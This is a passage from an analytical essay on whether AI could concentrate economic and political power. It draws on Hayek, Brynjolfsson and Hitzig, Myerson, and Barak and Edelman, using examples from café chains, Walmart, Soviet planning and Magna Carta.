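That comparison assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If a manager can't pass on her knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning her ovens without her, and the gain from coordination disappears. Central ownership then yields 1/6 and local ownership yields 1/6 plus a positive amount, so local ownership is always better. This is Hayek's argument in symbols, and it closely resembles Hart and Moore's point that an investor can't seize an entrepreneur's skill.

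Even when knowledge can travel, headquarters may be unable to digest it. With N similar cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 100 cafés and α at 0.2, it works out as follows:

| Cafés headquarters can keep track of | Coordination must multiply the value of effort by more than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

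An AI that lets headquarters follow all 100 cafés instead of 10 therefore cuts the required gain to a tenth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples that predate modern AI. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent.

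Those trends fit the theory but don't test it well, because cheap imports, highways and lax antitrust enforcement could also have helped big chains. The theory also allows for the opposite result, in which small businesses gain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that if headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to copy, a local owner can use it too. A single café with a good AI could get the purchasing and marketing advice that only a chain could once afford.

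They list other forces against centralization. AI still handles rare situations badly, distant controllers react too slowly for some decisions, and laws may require human judges or pilots. People may also lie to headquarters. Soviet factory managers routinely misreported what they could produce, and even a cleverer planner would plan badly with false figures. Walmart avoids part of this problem because headquarters gets sales figures directly from the cash registers.

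On balance, AI probably weakens Hayek's case, especially where sensors and sales records already capture what the person on the spot knows. But Lee's use of Hayek has a more basic flaw, because Hayek showed why central planning is wasteful, not why planners are weak. Stalin's planners wasted enormous amounts of food and steel, and he was still one of the most powerful people in history. Hayek himself warned in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that planning would give the planners too much power. If AI made planning work better, there would be one less practical reason to avoid it, but that danger would remain.

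### What happens to everyone else's bargaining power

Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to affect politics through jobs. He divides workers into networkers, who could do their jobs from home during the pandemic, and caretakers, who had to work in person. In the nineteenth century, motors replaced muscle power, while the telegraph and later electric communications made human brains more useful over long distances. Large organizations then needed many educated people to process information. Myerson suggests that this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread.

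Because AI replaces networkers, companies and government departments could become larger while fewer people direct them. Myerson fears that this would concentrate power across the world and undermine political institutions unless countries strengthen their local foundations. His earlier *Federalism and Incentives for Success of Democracy* (2006) shows that local government matters because a mayor who governs well becomes a credible candidate for national office, which gives national leaders a reason to behave. If a central system made a mayor's decisions the way Mrs. Fields made its shop managers' decisions, voters would learn little about who could govern.

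Myerson calls all such predictions informed speculation. The link between office work and democracy is hard to prove because education, trade and the outcomes of wars changed over the same period. Myerson's distinction also suggests that the old check may last longest among caretakers, such as the people who ran trains and power stations and put much of the pressure on Kapp. These workers can still strike after AI has replaced the clerks, at least until robots can do their work too.

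Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe two more ways economic power can become political power. Large companies can afford more lobbying, and companies whose AI summarizes the news and answers people's questions can influence what voters hear. They think the danger depends more on whether anyone can hold the people at the center to account than on centralization.

### Whether rivals would check each other

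The usual reply is that more than one owner will have advanced AI. Barak and Edelman expect a world much like ours, with conflict and competition, in which every side has advanced AI and no one system dominates. If one company's instances look for ways into a bank's computers, the bank's own instances can look for the same holes and close them. For most of 2026 several companies have had models of similar quality, so this reply describes the present fairly well, but it depends on several things staying true.

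The rivals have to remain close in both computing power and model quality. Two owners with equally good models aren't evenly matched if one can run 50 million instances and the other 500,000. Defense must also be possible with roughly equal resources. That seems realistic for software, where a defender can fix a flaw permanently, but less so for engineered diseases, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and the defender has to protect everyone.

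To check an owner's power, rivals must also notice the threat early and want to stop it. They might prefer to divide a market with the owner or support the same politician. The United States didn't use its four-year nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, partly because it had few bombs, a tired army and voters who wanted their soldiers home. That is encouraging, but the restraint came largely from people who could refuse to keep fighting, not from a rival.

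Keeping several competing owners may conflict with other kinds of safety. In slides for a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan warns that many proposed defenses against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power. If only two approved companies could train the best models, terrorists would have a harder time getting those models, but each company would have only one rival to check it.

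Rival companies in the same country also share a government. If the US government were seizing control, American companies couldn't check it as rival states might, because it could give them all orders at once. Courts, legislatures and officials who can still say no would have to check it instead.

Even a stable balance of power among owners mainly protects the owners. In 1215, English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta, which limited what he could take from them and promised lawful judgment to free men. Most of its protections did not apply to the unfree, who made up much of the English population.
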